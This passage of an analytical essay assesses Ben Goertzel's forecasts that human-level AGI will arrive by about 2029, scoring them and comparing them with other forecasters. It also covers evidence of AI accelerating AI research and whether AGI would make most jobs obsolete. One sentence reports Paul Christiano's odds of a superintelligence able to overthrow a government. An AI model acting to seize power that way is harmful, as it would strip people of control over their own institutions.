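In May 2023 he gave no date, but told the news agency AFP, in an interview published as The Star's *Expert* (2023), that there was reason to believe AGI was years rather than decades away. He gave the range of three to eight years early in 2024, first to Koetsier and then at a conference in Panama on 1 March. Live Science's *AI singularity may come in 2027 with artificial 'super intelligence'* reports that he called 2029 or 2030 the likeliest years and 2027 the earliest. He also said that he could be wrong, and that AGI might need "a quantum computer with a million qubits or something", which is far beyond any existing machine.

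Late that year he told TechRadar that human-level AGI was three to five years away, and that one or two years would not be impossible, though that was not his own feeling. In an interview in Paris, probably around the middle of 2025, he estimated two to seven years, according to crypto.news' *SingularityNET’s Dr. Ben Goertzel on AGI, crypto and the end of jobs*. In January 2026, in *Nine Predictions for AI in 2026, from the Father of AGI*, Goertzel (2026) put his best guess at 2027–28.

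The calendar years Goertzel predicts have barely changed. His forecasts from early 2024, mid-2025 and mid-2026 all give the same range, 2027 to 2032, and the narrower forecasts he made in between fall inside it. The midpoint of his forecast was around autumn 2029 when he spoke to Koetsier and October 2028 in the April 2026 interview, so it moved about a year earlier in a little over two years. "Two to three years" sounds much more urgent than "three to eight years" mostly because time has passed since the earlier forecast.

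The forecast that made headlines in April 2026 was therefore not a sudden change of mind. The date he predicted was slightly later than the one he had published in January.

From 2001 to 2020, Goertzel's predicted dates for AGI moved back roughly as fast as the years passed, a common fault in AI forecasting. He always put his team somewhere between four and seven years from success, provided somebody funded it. Since 2024 he has kept his date fixed, which is to his credit in this respect. The absence of AGI in 2024, 2025 and most of 2026 does not count against him, because he thought it unlikely to come that early.

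Goertzel's steadiness is less impressive if he isn't responding to new evidence. Between early 2024 and late 2026, LLMs proved able to manage long chains of reasoning that he had thought needed other methods. Such a surprise would normally make a forecast earlier, and perhaps it moved his by the year or so that separates the two midpoints. Or he may consider it irrelevant, because LLMs still lack continual learning and he never expected them to become AGI unaided. Or he may be attached to 2029 because it is Kurzweil's year. His public statements fit all three possibilities, and he has not explained how any particular result changed his estimate.

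His forecast for the period after AGI has been fairly stable as well. In 2001 he expected a dramatically smarter system a few years after a human-level one, in 2020 a superhuman one in under three years, and in 2024 a radically superhuman one within a few years. He told Shapira that the machine would be significantly superhuman within six to twelve months and "way superhuman" one or two years later.

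### Nine predictions for 2026

The January article is the best available test of Goertzel's judgement over a short period, because its predictions were for a single year that is almost over. Goertzel expected AI to contribute to mathematical problems that had been open for decades, "possibly including progress on" the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. In November, AI proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis.

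This forecast was correct, and it was bolder than it looks now. As late as August, Schneier judged AI models to be far from matching experienced mathematicians. If anything, Goertzel was too cautious, since he predicted progress and a complete proof appeared that year.

The other predictions are harder to mark:

- Assistants would have long-term memory and understand their users' goals over time. By the spring he was telling Shapira that Claude could carry things over from one session to the next and that OpenAI's version was "a little flaky".
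- AI would make art with "genuine novelty", and would join short video clips into longer animation with a coherent story.
- Business software would know what it did not know, and AI agents would help to manage organisations.
- Robots would move through homes and offices and fetch things, and translation would show "real progress" for languages with little presence online.

In almost any year when AI improves, most of that list could pass or fail depending on how strict the judge is. To avoid this, he would have needed to name a test in advance, such as a robot fetching a cup from the kitchen in nine out of ten unfamiliar homes.

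In the ninth prediction, Goertzel wrote that the arrival of AGI in 2026 was "possible, not probable", a claim that no outcome that year could contradict.

### Forecasts by others since the 1950s

Researchers were confidently predicting when AGI would arrive long before Goertzel's career began. American Heritage (2001) quotes Marvin Minsky, head of MIT's AI laboratory, as saying in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. At about the same time Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, promised that by 1985 machines would be able to do any work a man can do. By 1982 Minsky was calling AI one of the hardest problems science had ever undertaken.

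The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, collects more of these. It attributes to Minsky the 1970 statement that "in from three to eight years" a machine would have the general intelligence of an average human being. Goertzel gave the same range in 2024 for a machine as clever as a really smart human. The attribution to Minsky is less secure than the 1967 quotation, so the coincidence is weak evidence. A forecast by Hans Moravec, the roboticist whose estimate for the retina Kurzweil later used, is more relevant. In 1988 Moravec was confident that exponential growth would lead to computers with humanlike abilities by around 2010. He reasoned from the same kind of curve as Kurzweil, but his date was 19 years earlier.

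The failure of earlier forecasts does not show that a new prediction of AGI in three years is wrong. Every forecast of AGI by a date that has already passed has failed, and this would be true whether AGI were a year away or a century away. A website that collects only incorrect predictions also cannot show how often forecasters are right. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) finds that expecting too little progress was the more common mistake of the past 18 months.

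Minsky and Simon knew as much about AI as anyone alive when they made their failed forecasts, but they did not know how much work remained. People listen to Goertzel's date because of his long experience, but that experience does not guarantee that he knows how much work remains now.

### Why a range needs a probability

Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, which began as a way of marking weather forecasts. The forecaster gives an event a probability, p. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and the score is the square of the difference:

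(p − outcome)²

A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25 every time, so a forecaster needs to do better than that to be of any use. Take the event "human-level AGI arrives by 20 April 2029", which is the later end of Goertzel's forecast:

| Probability given | Score if AGI arrives by then | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
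| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 55% | 0.2025 | 0.3025 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |

When Goertzel says that AGI could arrive in two to three years, he might mean any of the first three rows. Depending on which he means, a miss could be anything from a serious error to a slightly unlucky guess. In Panama he said it seemed "quite plausible" that AGI could arrive within three to eight years, which would fit even the last row, since people often call something plausible when they think it probably won't happen.

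"Two to three years" also implies that AGI will not come before April 2028, so scoring the whole forecast takes three probabilities. Suppose Goertzel gave 15 per cent to an arrival before April 2028, 50 per cent to the following year and 35 per cent to any later time or never. The score is the sum of the squared errors for the three periods, from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible one. If AGI came in the year he named, he would score 0.15² + 0.5² + 0.35², or 0.395. If it came later, he would score 0.695. Someone with no idea, who gave each period a third, would score about 0.667 whatever happened. On those numbers, Goertzel would do much better than that person if he were right and only slightly worse if AGI came late.

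A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because an event correctly given an 80 per cent chance will still fail to happen one time in five. Judging Goertzel would take many forecasts with probabilities. If he had given each of the five expired forecasts 80 per cent, without conditions, his average Brier score would be 0.64, far worse than the 0.25 he would have got by giving each 50 per cent. When the conditions are taken into account, he has no score.

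By contrast, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that it was "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Nobody did, but his short qualifier showed that he was far from sure. If he meant 51 per cent, his Brier score was about 0.26.

Goertzel has used more careful methods than those behind his own forecasts. He, Seth Baum and Ted Goertzel surveyed AGI experts at the 2009 AGI conference and published the results as *How long until human-level AI?* in a journal of technological forecasting. According to Baum's *Artificial General Intelligence Research Page*, they adapted their questions from earlier expert elicitations, structured surveys that normally ask specialists for probabilities rather than single answers. People who attend a conference on AGI are more likely than other AI researchers to think it achievable, so the survey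 is a poor guide to opinion in the field as a whole.

Goertzel seems to distrust probabilities about the future of the species. When Shapira asked him for the probability that AI would end in catastrophe, he offered π per cent and said that trying to pinpoint odds for something like this was "a fool's game" because the uncertainty is so wide. But probabilities can express wide uncertainty, at least about the date of AGI. He could, for example, give AGI a 10 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2027, 50 per cent by the end of 2029 and 80 per cent by the end of 2032. Those probabilities would cover the same years as the range he gave Shapira, and anyone could score them afterwards.

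## How his date compares with other forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute began a new survey of its expert panel, LEAP, on 20 April 2026, the listed date of Goertzel's interview. The median expert expected AGI in 2050, according to LEAP's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In November the AI Futures Project, a research group that models AI progress, gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that an AI able to do all white-collar work would exist before 2028. Goertzel's window of April 2028 to April 2029 falls between these dates, much closer to the earlier one. Several other forecasters have moved their forecasts closer to his since the interview.

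### Forecasts current in late 2026

In October 2026 The Free Press Journal ("'It's Soon'") reported that Demis Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years, or between October 2028 and October 2029. In March 2025 he had said five to ten years. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he said. He now gives nearly the same date as Goertzel, but for a harder milestone, because his definition of AGI requires the full range of human cognitive abilities.

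Shane Legg's forecast is even earlier, but for a less demanding kind of AGI. Digg's "Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot" (November 2026) reports that he put the chance of minimal AGI by then at over 50%, with 65% as a provisional estimate. Minimal AGI only has to do the mental tasks that most people can do, so it could arrive before 2028 and still fall short of Goertzel's standard of a very capable human.

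Early in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He thinks AI will be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

Members of the AI Futures Project have also brought their forecasts forward. In April, the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A leading AI company has reached this stage when it would rather lose its human programmers than its coding AI. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) went much further in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all think that AI able to replace a company's whole human research staff will probably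 arrive in 2027. Their probability of 35 to 65 per cent is for the next step, AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all mental tasks.

Those forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano makes the same assumption in his forecast. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. Goertzel attached no such assumption to his date.

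Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait than Goertzel does. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he gives about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, will produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo, who debated him, puts that chance at over 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

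The forecasting site Metaculus pools estimates from anyone who wants to take part. In December 2025, its forecast for "weakly general AI" was October 2027, based on about 1,700 estimates. A system could reach that milestone by passing a short list of tests, including a conversation test, school mathematics and a video game, without making the leaps that Goertzel has in mind.

| Forecaster | Event | Date or probability | Method |
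|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, December 2025 | A system that passes a short list of tests | October 2027 | Pooled estimates |
| Goertzel, April 2026 | A machine as generally intelligent as a very capable person | April 2028 to April 2029 | Kurzweil's curve and his own judgement |
| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | AI better than a top-tenth professional in every office occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 | Survey |
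| Hassabis, October 2026 | The full range of human cognitive abilities | October 2028 to October 2029 | Judgement |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can do all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | Models and judgement |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 | Argument from progress in mathematics |
| Legg, November 2026 | The mental tasks most people can do | 65% before 2028 | Judgement |
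| Erdil, November 2026 | AI better than any expert; full automation | About 20% before 2029; median 2040 | Judgement |

### LEAP's median of 2050

LEAP's demanding definition of AGI requires a commercially available system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much as the professional.

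LEAP first asked how likely it was that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. The median expert said 80%. It then asked what year this would happen, assuming it did. The median answer was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

The headline date of 2050 is therefore conditional. Multiplying the two answers gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25) and a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). If the chance rises in a straight line between the published points, it reaches 50% around 2057. These figures are rough, because the median answers to two separate questions may not combine as one person's answers would, but they put the experts even further from Goertzel than the 2050 date does.

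The same experts expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2030. The panel's superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments, expected this by 2028. These dates are compatible with the panel's AGI dates. A programming task that takes an expert eight hours usually has a clear goal and a testable result. LEAP's AGI has to master every office occupation, so its date depends on the occupation that takes AI longest to master. It also has to be affordable and convince most of the panel.

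The survey may already be out of date in the areas where AI is progressing fastest. It used a benchmark from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. The benchmark measures tasks by how long they take a human expert. The experts' median forecast for the longest task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The experts also answered before OpenAI disclosed its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September.

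### Why the dates are so far apart

Two people can agree on the pace of progress and still forecast dates years apart. Suppose Asha and Tom both start from that Mythos result, rounded to three hours, and expect task length to double every six months.

Asha will call a system AGI when it can do a software task that takes an expert a working month (160 hours). Going from 3 hours to 160 takes about 5.7 doublings, or 34 months, which puts her date at March 2029, inside Goertzel's window.

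Tom requires a full year's work, 2,000 hours, which takes 9.4 doublings and gives a date of January 2031. He also requires it in every office occupation. He and Asha both think the slowest occupation is four years behind software, so his final date is January 2035. Their dates are almost six years apart only because they disagree about the meaning of a word.

Suppose a third person accepts Asha's milestone but expects a doubling only every twelve months. That person's date is early 2032, three years after hers. The four-year lag and both doubling times are invented, though six months is not extreme. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, calculated that task lengths were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. Tenfold a year is a doubling about every three and a half months.

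Forecast dates depend a great deal on which event is being forecast. In one survey, the same panel of experts gave dates 20 years apart for long software tasks and for AGI.

Disagreement about progress can matter just as much. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points to one setting in the AI Futures Model, which controls whether each doubling of task length is easier than the last. Changing that setting could move the forecast date for an automated coder from 2028 to 2049, even with the same definition of an automated coder. The simpler model has 8 parameters instead of 33 and puts the automation of 99 per cent of AI research around 2032. Erdil and Kokotajlo also disagree about progress, giving the same event by the same date probabilities of about 20 per cent and over 50 per cent respectively.

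The choice of forecasters seems to matter less, at least within LEAP. Superforecasters put AGI in 2047, only three years earlier than the experts did. The groups differed more on eight-hour software tasks, for which the public's median was 2037, nine years after the superforecasters'. But LEAP's experts come from varied fields. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the 277 who answered an earlier survey included 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. Few of them model AGI timelines full-time. People who do are more likely to have chosen the work because they think AGI is close, but they also follow the evidence more closely, so it is unclear whether their earlier dates reflect selection or knowledge.

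These three influences overlap, so one cannot add up their effects in years to explain the whole spread. Hassabis's forecast is probably the most informative comparison for Goertzel's, since both require something well beyond a typical person. LEAP's 2050 is the least informative, since even a very capable person is not better than 90% of professionals in every occupation.

### AI that speeds up AI research

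Most of the forecasters who changed their dates in the autumn of 2026 said they did so because they think AI has begun to speed up its own development, and that this will bring later milestones closer together.

The main evidence comes from a small METR team that spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October, interviewing about 15 employees and examining benchmark results, computing use and staff numbers. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of it.

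That estimate is very uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on the benchmark analysis, and 1.4 times when the analysis includes models from all developers. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

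#### From a speed-up to a date

The AI Futures Project's method shows how an estimate of this kind becomes a forecast. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, describe a simple version with three inputs. Kokotajlo's estimates in August were these:

- AI was making programmers at the leading companies twice as fast.
- The gain, which is the speed-up minus one, doubled every five months.
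- A company could do without human programmers when the speed-up reached 20 times.

The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. Anthropic's staff surveys, after a correction, suggest a doubling every three and a half months, which would move the date to November 2027. Employees report in the surveys how much faster they feel they work, and Kokotajlo thinks they probably overestimate it.

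Lifland and his co-authors then calculated from METR's finding that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast (80% of a doubling, on a logarithmic scale, is 2^0.8, or about 1.7). Even in the most aggressive version of their model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. Most of their extrapolations from the new figure put fully automated AI research in 2027, though one put it in mid-2028.

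The group deserves credit for saying plainly that its model had failed and for changing its forecast within days. But a large change that depends mainly on one report warrants no more confidence than the report itself. If METR's figure for all developers, 1.4, is used and the 80% is kept, the part due to AI falls to about 1.3.

#### How good AI is at choosing experiments

Besides writing code, researchers have to decide which experiments are worth running and what the results mean, an ability they call taste. Until 2026, forecasters had mostly guessed how fast AI was acquiring it.

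Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured part of it in *TasteVal*. They built eight open-ended AI research problems, such as choosing training data for a language model. The model under test acts as the Researcher, which designs experiments and interprets the reports but never writes code. A separate AI, the Coder, runs the experiments and is the same for every Researcher. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip.

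Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same Coder and budget and could not use AI to design experiments. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the standard. If the expert who made that attempt needed 20 hours of computing to reach a certain score and the model needs 10, the model has a compute multiplier of 2.

The best of the 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It cost $282 per attempt on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, whereas it previously doubled every 14 months.

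The final scores have improved much less dramatically. When results are compared without accounting for the computing used, the leading models' performance has doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no sign of acceleration. The newest models reach an expert's result far sooner than older ones, which is very valuable to a company short of chips. But the steady improvement in final scores may be the better guide for a forecast that needs a breakthrough.

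Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas. They had an AI label 540 of the models' submissions as tuned, composed, modified or invented, where an invention needed at least one structural component that did not exist in the literature. It found no inventions. The human experts' submissions contained none either, and most of them combined published methods. The result is therefore weak evidence for Goertzel's complaint that LLMs only recombine what people have fed into them. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent much.

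When Jaffe and Sherburn put their newer rate into the AI Futures Model, its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call such results "naive extrapolations, not forecasts". The calculation assumes that the trend continues, that it holds for experiments on thousands of chips, and that AI's ability to choose worthwhile problems, which TasteVal does not test, improves just as fast.

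#### The analogy with mathematics

Patel argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which AI now excels. Mathematicians want understanding, which a long list of solved problems does not necessarily provide. An AI company mainly wants to know whether a new method makes training cheaper or the model better, and a computer can measure that. Persistence and a wide knowledge of neighbouring fields may be enough to find many such improvements.

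He gives the transformer as an example. Several of the ideas behind it were already known before the 2017 paper that introduced it, and his friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks people could have invented it two years earlier. If so, a system that tirelessly tried combinations might have found it without a great insight.

Patel also cites the companies' own figures. Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research and development work that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to more than 26% in August. At OpenAI, the researchers who use internal coding agents most heavily went from about $1,000 of use a day to over $7,000 in one summer. The OpenAI figure measures spending, which can rise sevenfold without a matching rise in what the company learns.

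Goertzel's date depends on someone solving continual learning. Kokotajlo expects automated researchers to close such gaps quickly. If Kokotajlo is right, human-level AGI could arrive by 2029 even though no human researcher has a solution yet. Goertzel would then be right about the date, but for a different reason than the one he gives.

### Reasons for a slower path

Erdil doubts the feedback loop, but he accepts that AI is improving fast. He predicts that in 2027 AI systems will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam, and robots will fold laundry at roughly human speed.

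In the fast scenario, a company has a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real data. Better AI uses them more efficiently to produce still better AI, and this repeats through many orders of magnitude until perhaps ten years of progress fit into six months. Erdil thinks the evidence does not justify much confidence in this scenario, and gives it a 10 to 20 per cent chance over the next three years. The loop can start and then stop if improvements get harder to find faster than the AI gets better at finding them, and experiments still take time on real machines.

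An economic model that Jaffe and Sherburn discuss quantifies this condition using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Progress sustains itself only if each extra point on the index raises effective research effort by more than about 15%. The economists estimated about 9%. Adding TasteVal's rate of improvement raises the loop above the threshold for most plausible values, but only when AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people. If a third of the spending goes to human researchers, the loop sustains itself only under the more favourable assumptions, and never when experiments take more than about 30% of the budget.

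Researchers at the frontier also seldom have a clear score to aim at, as they would on a benchmark. On half of the TasteVal problems, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method, so the models had to work out for themselves what a good result was. The multiplier fell by roughly half for both models they tried. With four problems the drop could be chance, but it is what one would expect. The models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from luck. The best human attempts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

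Some of the recent speed may also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth in task lengths will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets and companies can no longer expand it so cheaply. Even so, the post's median forecast for AGI was about three years away, again close to Goertzel's date.

The last reason comes from Patel, who believes in short timelines himself. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says it is "totally wrong" to look at a system like GPT-6 and conclude that it can automate all white-collar work, because models still lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive. His forecast for 2030 therefore depends on AI research removing that weakness. If the research needs more chips, data and time than the optimists expect, the result is roughly Erdil's date of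 2040.

The feedback loop has probably started, but it is not yet clear that it can sustain itself. AGI by April 2029 is therefore considerably more likely than it seemed when Goertzel spoke, though Erdil could still be right.

### How recent forecasts turned out

Todd compared 18 months of AI progress with several groups' forecasts. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it. For the most part, only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic, and a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have predicted progress well.

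| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers' median: about 2054 | 2026 |
| FrontierMath, research-level mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Task length at 80% reliability | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
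| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI assistance | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

The largest miss is in the first row, from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, so ignorance of the field cannot explain it. Todd gave a comparable event a 7% chance of happening by December 2027. If it happens, his Brier score would be about 0.86, close to the worst possible. He was more optimistic than most forecasters on the two benchmarks in the table, and AI still far exceeded his forecasts.

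*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario of a very rapid take-off, did comparatively well. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on its numerical predictions was about 65% as fast as it described, and later raised this estimate to about 75%. The scenario underestimated how much the largest AI company would earn, putting it at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion.

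Another scorecard, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), gives the opposite impression. Of the five predictions it had settled by September 2026, only one had come true, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The failures included Elon Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 claim that hospitals should stop training radiologists. The sample is tiny, and the site picks the most prominent claims, which are more likely to be extreme. The contrast with Todd is that AI exceeded expectations on tests with clear answers, while the forecasts that failed were mostly about replacing people or surpassing them in general.

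Goertzel's forecast belongs with the second kind. Todd's comparison shows that a forecast is not less credible merely because it predicts fast progress, and that experts and superforecasters are not necessarily accurate because they are cautious. The comparison is much less useful for judging when AGI will arrive. Most forecasters, including Todd, also expected no large effects on employment or GDP by now, and they were right. Forecasters can therefore greatly underestimate progress on benchmarks and still be about right about its effects on the world.

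In August 2025 Todd expected AI to reach 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, and it reached 94% in about a quarter of the expected time. If LEAP's 24-year wait for AGI shrank in the same proportion, to correct for its past underestimates of progress, the date would be 2032, still three years after Goertzel's deadline. This correction deserves little weight, because forecasters have already learned from their misses, as Todd did by the end of 2025, and a score on fixed problems can rise quickly while the hardest office occupation barely changes. None of the measures in the table tests continual learning.

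## Whether human-level AGI would make most jobs obsolete

Goertzel's claim that human-level AGI would make most jobs obsolete could be true even if AGI comes decades after 2029, and false even if it comes on time, because it is about employers as much as machines. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Human-level AGI can do any job that a person can do.
2. It can do those jobs more cheaply.
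3. Employers, customers and the law accept it in place of people.
4. No comparable amount of new work appears for people.

If only premise 4 fails, today's jobs disappear but people find others, as happened when machines took over most farm work.

### Automatable tasks and obsolete jobs

A task is automatable if a machine could do it, even if none does yet. A job is obsolete when employers no longer have reason to hire a person for it. Automatable tasks do not by themselves make a job obsolete, because most jobs combine many tasks and demand can grow when a task gets cheaper.

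In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a machine-learning conference in July 2026, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) divided software engineering into three layers: deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering the result, which includes testing it, fitting it into customers' systems and taking responsibility for it. AI is shrinking the coding layer, which was only about a third of the work before.

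Suppose a company has 30 engineers who spend a third of their time coding, and AI takes over all of the coding. The company then needs 20 engineers to produce the same output. If software gets cheaper and customers order 50% more of it, the company needs 30 again, and if they order twice as much, it needs 40.

Narayanan gives several examples of employment that held steady or grew. Cash machines made it affordable for banks to open more branches, which still needed tellers. Radiologists have enthusiastically adopted AI, and there are more of them now than when Geoffrey Hinton predicted their demise. Narayanan says AI was almost as good as human translators nearly a decade ago, yet their employment has stayed roughly stable, partly because there is no limit to how much text people might want translated.

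These precedents are strong evidence about machines that do part of a job, but weaker evidence about AGI. Radiologists kept their jobs partly because the software read scans and did little else. A human-level AGI could also decide what to build and deliver it, so there would be no layers of human work left to expand. Narayanan expects people to stay in control, as a crane operator controls a machine that does the heavy lifting. But that depends on people choosing to keep control, and a competitor may choose not to.

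### What AGI could do, and what it would cost

For mental work, premise 1 is close to true by definition. A very capable person couldn't do every office job tomorrow but could learn most of them, and one copy of an AGI could probably pass on what it learned to the others.

AGI would need robots to do physical work. The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home. Most other jobs require someone to be present, and many involve manual work. In the opinion article *The Great Workplace Transition fails without new economic systems*, Goertzel concedes that the world is "still waiting for robot butlers". Replacing a "vast majority" of jobs would therefore require enormous numbers of capable robots, which nobody will have on the day AGI arrives. The investor Vinod Khosla, who also thinks AI will be able to do 80% of jobs, expects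 a billion two-legged robots, but over the next decade (Rogelberg, 2026, *OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla predicts today's 5-year-olds won't ever need to get...*).

The cost of an AI worker depends on how much computing it needs. If Carlsmith's best guess of the computing needed to match the brain is right, and someone develops the software, one Nvidia H100 could run a worker. Spread over four years of continuous use, the chip's $26,000 price comes to about 74 cents an hour, before electricity, buildings and profit. At the top of Carlsmith's plausible range, the worker would need 100 chips and cost $74 an hour, more than most people earn. Early AGI might well be too expensive for ordinary jobs, though chip prices would keep falling.

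Mistakes also add to the cost. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years, measuring reliability separately from accuracy. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points. Suppose an employer uses an agent that processes 100 invoices a day with 70% accuracy. If it always fails on the same kinds of invoice, a clerk can handle those 30 and leave the rest, but if it fails at random, the clerk has to check all 100.

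Unreliability is a good reason to doubt that today's agents can replace most workers, but not to doubt that AGI could, because a machine that made unpredictable errors on three invoices in ten would hardly have the general intelligence of a very capable person.

### Whether employers, customers and the law would accept it

Goertzel himself has given some of the best evidence against quick acceptance of automation. On the Future of Life Institute Podcast, he said that friends of his had automated the drive-through at some McDonald's restaurants. The system worked when he used it, but McDonald's withdrew it for organisational reasons. He also said that more than ten years earlier he had seen a hospital in Shanghai where patients described their symptoms to a chatbot while they waited, and that American hospitals still had nothing similar. He described lawyers, whom licensing protects from competition,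 charging for an hour's work that took them two minutes with ChatGPT.

Goertzel blames the delay on people. He says adoption is "gated by human stupidity", culture and ego, so a machine has to be much better or much cheaper than a person before institutions adopt it. Narayanan suggests that the people who deploy AI without much success may know something about its limits that its developers don't.

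A survey of French companies supports Narayanan on this point. Genre and Parpais, writing for the Banque de France, report that two-thirds of firms with 20 or more employees were using generative AI at the start of 2026, mainly in support functions. Most firms had not found a way to use it in their core operations.

Legal liability is another obstacle to replacing human workers. If a structural engineer signs off a bridge that falls down, the client can sue and the profession can withdraw the engineer's licence. An AI has no licence to lose and no money to pay damages, so a person or company has to answer for its work and will want to check it. Narayanan thinks that, for now, an agent can be any two of general-purpose, fully automated and deployed where the stakes are high, but not all three. But liability is more likely to delay the use of AGI in these jobs than to prevent it permanently.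 Once an AI has a better record than human engineers, an insurer could charge less to cover it than to cover them.

ZDNET's *Future ChatGPT versions could replace a majority of work people do today* reports that Goertzel exempted work that is essentially about human contact, such as that of preschool teachers, political strategists and artists. He gave Wells a similar list that included nurses. Yet in 2023 he was promoting a robot nurse called Grace, and he told AFP, in the interview in The Star, that AGI would make such robots "even better companions". He also called education an "amazing market" for humanoid robots.

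If he is right about the robots, being warm and attentive will not protect a nurse's job. A preference for humans simply because they are human would protect it. Chess fans have such a preference, and still follow human champions although computers play far better. The preference may well last, but it would have to be very widespread to keep most people in work.

### Comparative advantage

Economists' standard answer to the fear that machines will be better at everything is the principle of comparative advantage. People can gain from specialising even when someone else is better at every task, because time spent on one task can't be spent on another.

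Take a firm that drafts contracts and advises clients by phone. In an hour, its one AI worker can draft 20 contracts or take 10 calls. Maria, its human employee, can draft 1 contract or take 5 calls. The AI is better at both, but each call it takes costs the firm two contracts, while each call Maria takes costs a fifth of a contract. The firm has to take 5 calls an hour:

| Arrangement | Calls per hour | Contracts per hour |
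|---|---|---|
| The AI does everything and Maria has no job | 5 | 10 |
| The AI takes the calls and Maria drafts | 5 | 11 |
| Maria takes the calls and the AI drafts | 5 | 20 |

Maria is the worse worker at both tasks, and the firm still doubles its output of contracts by employing her.

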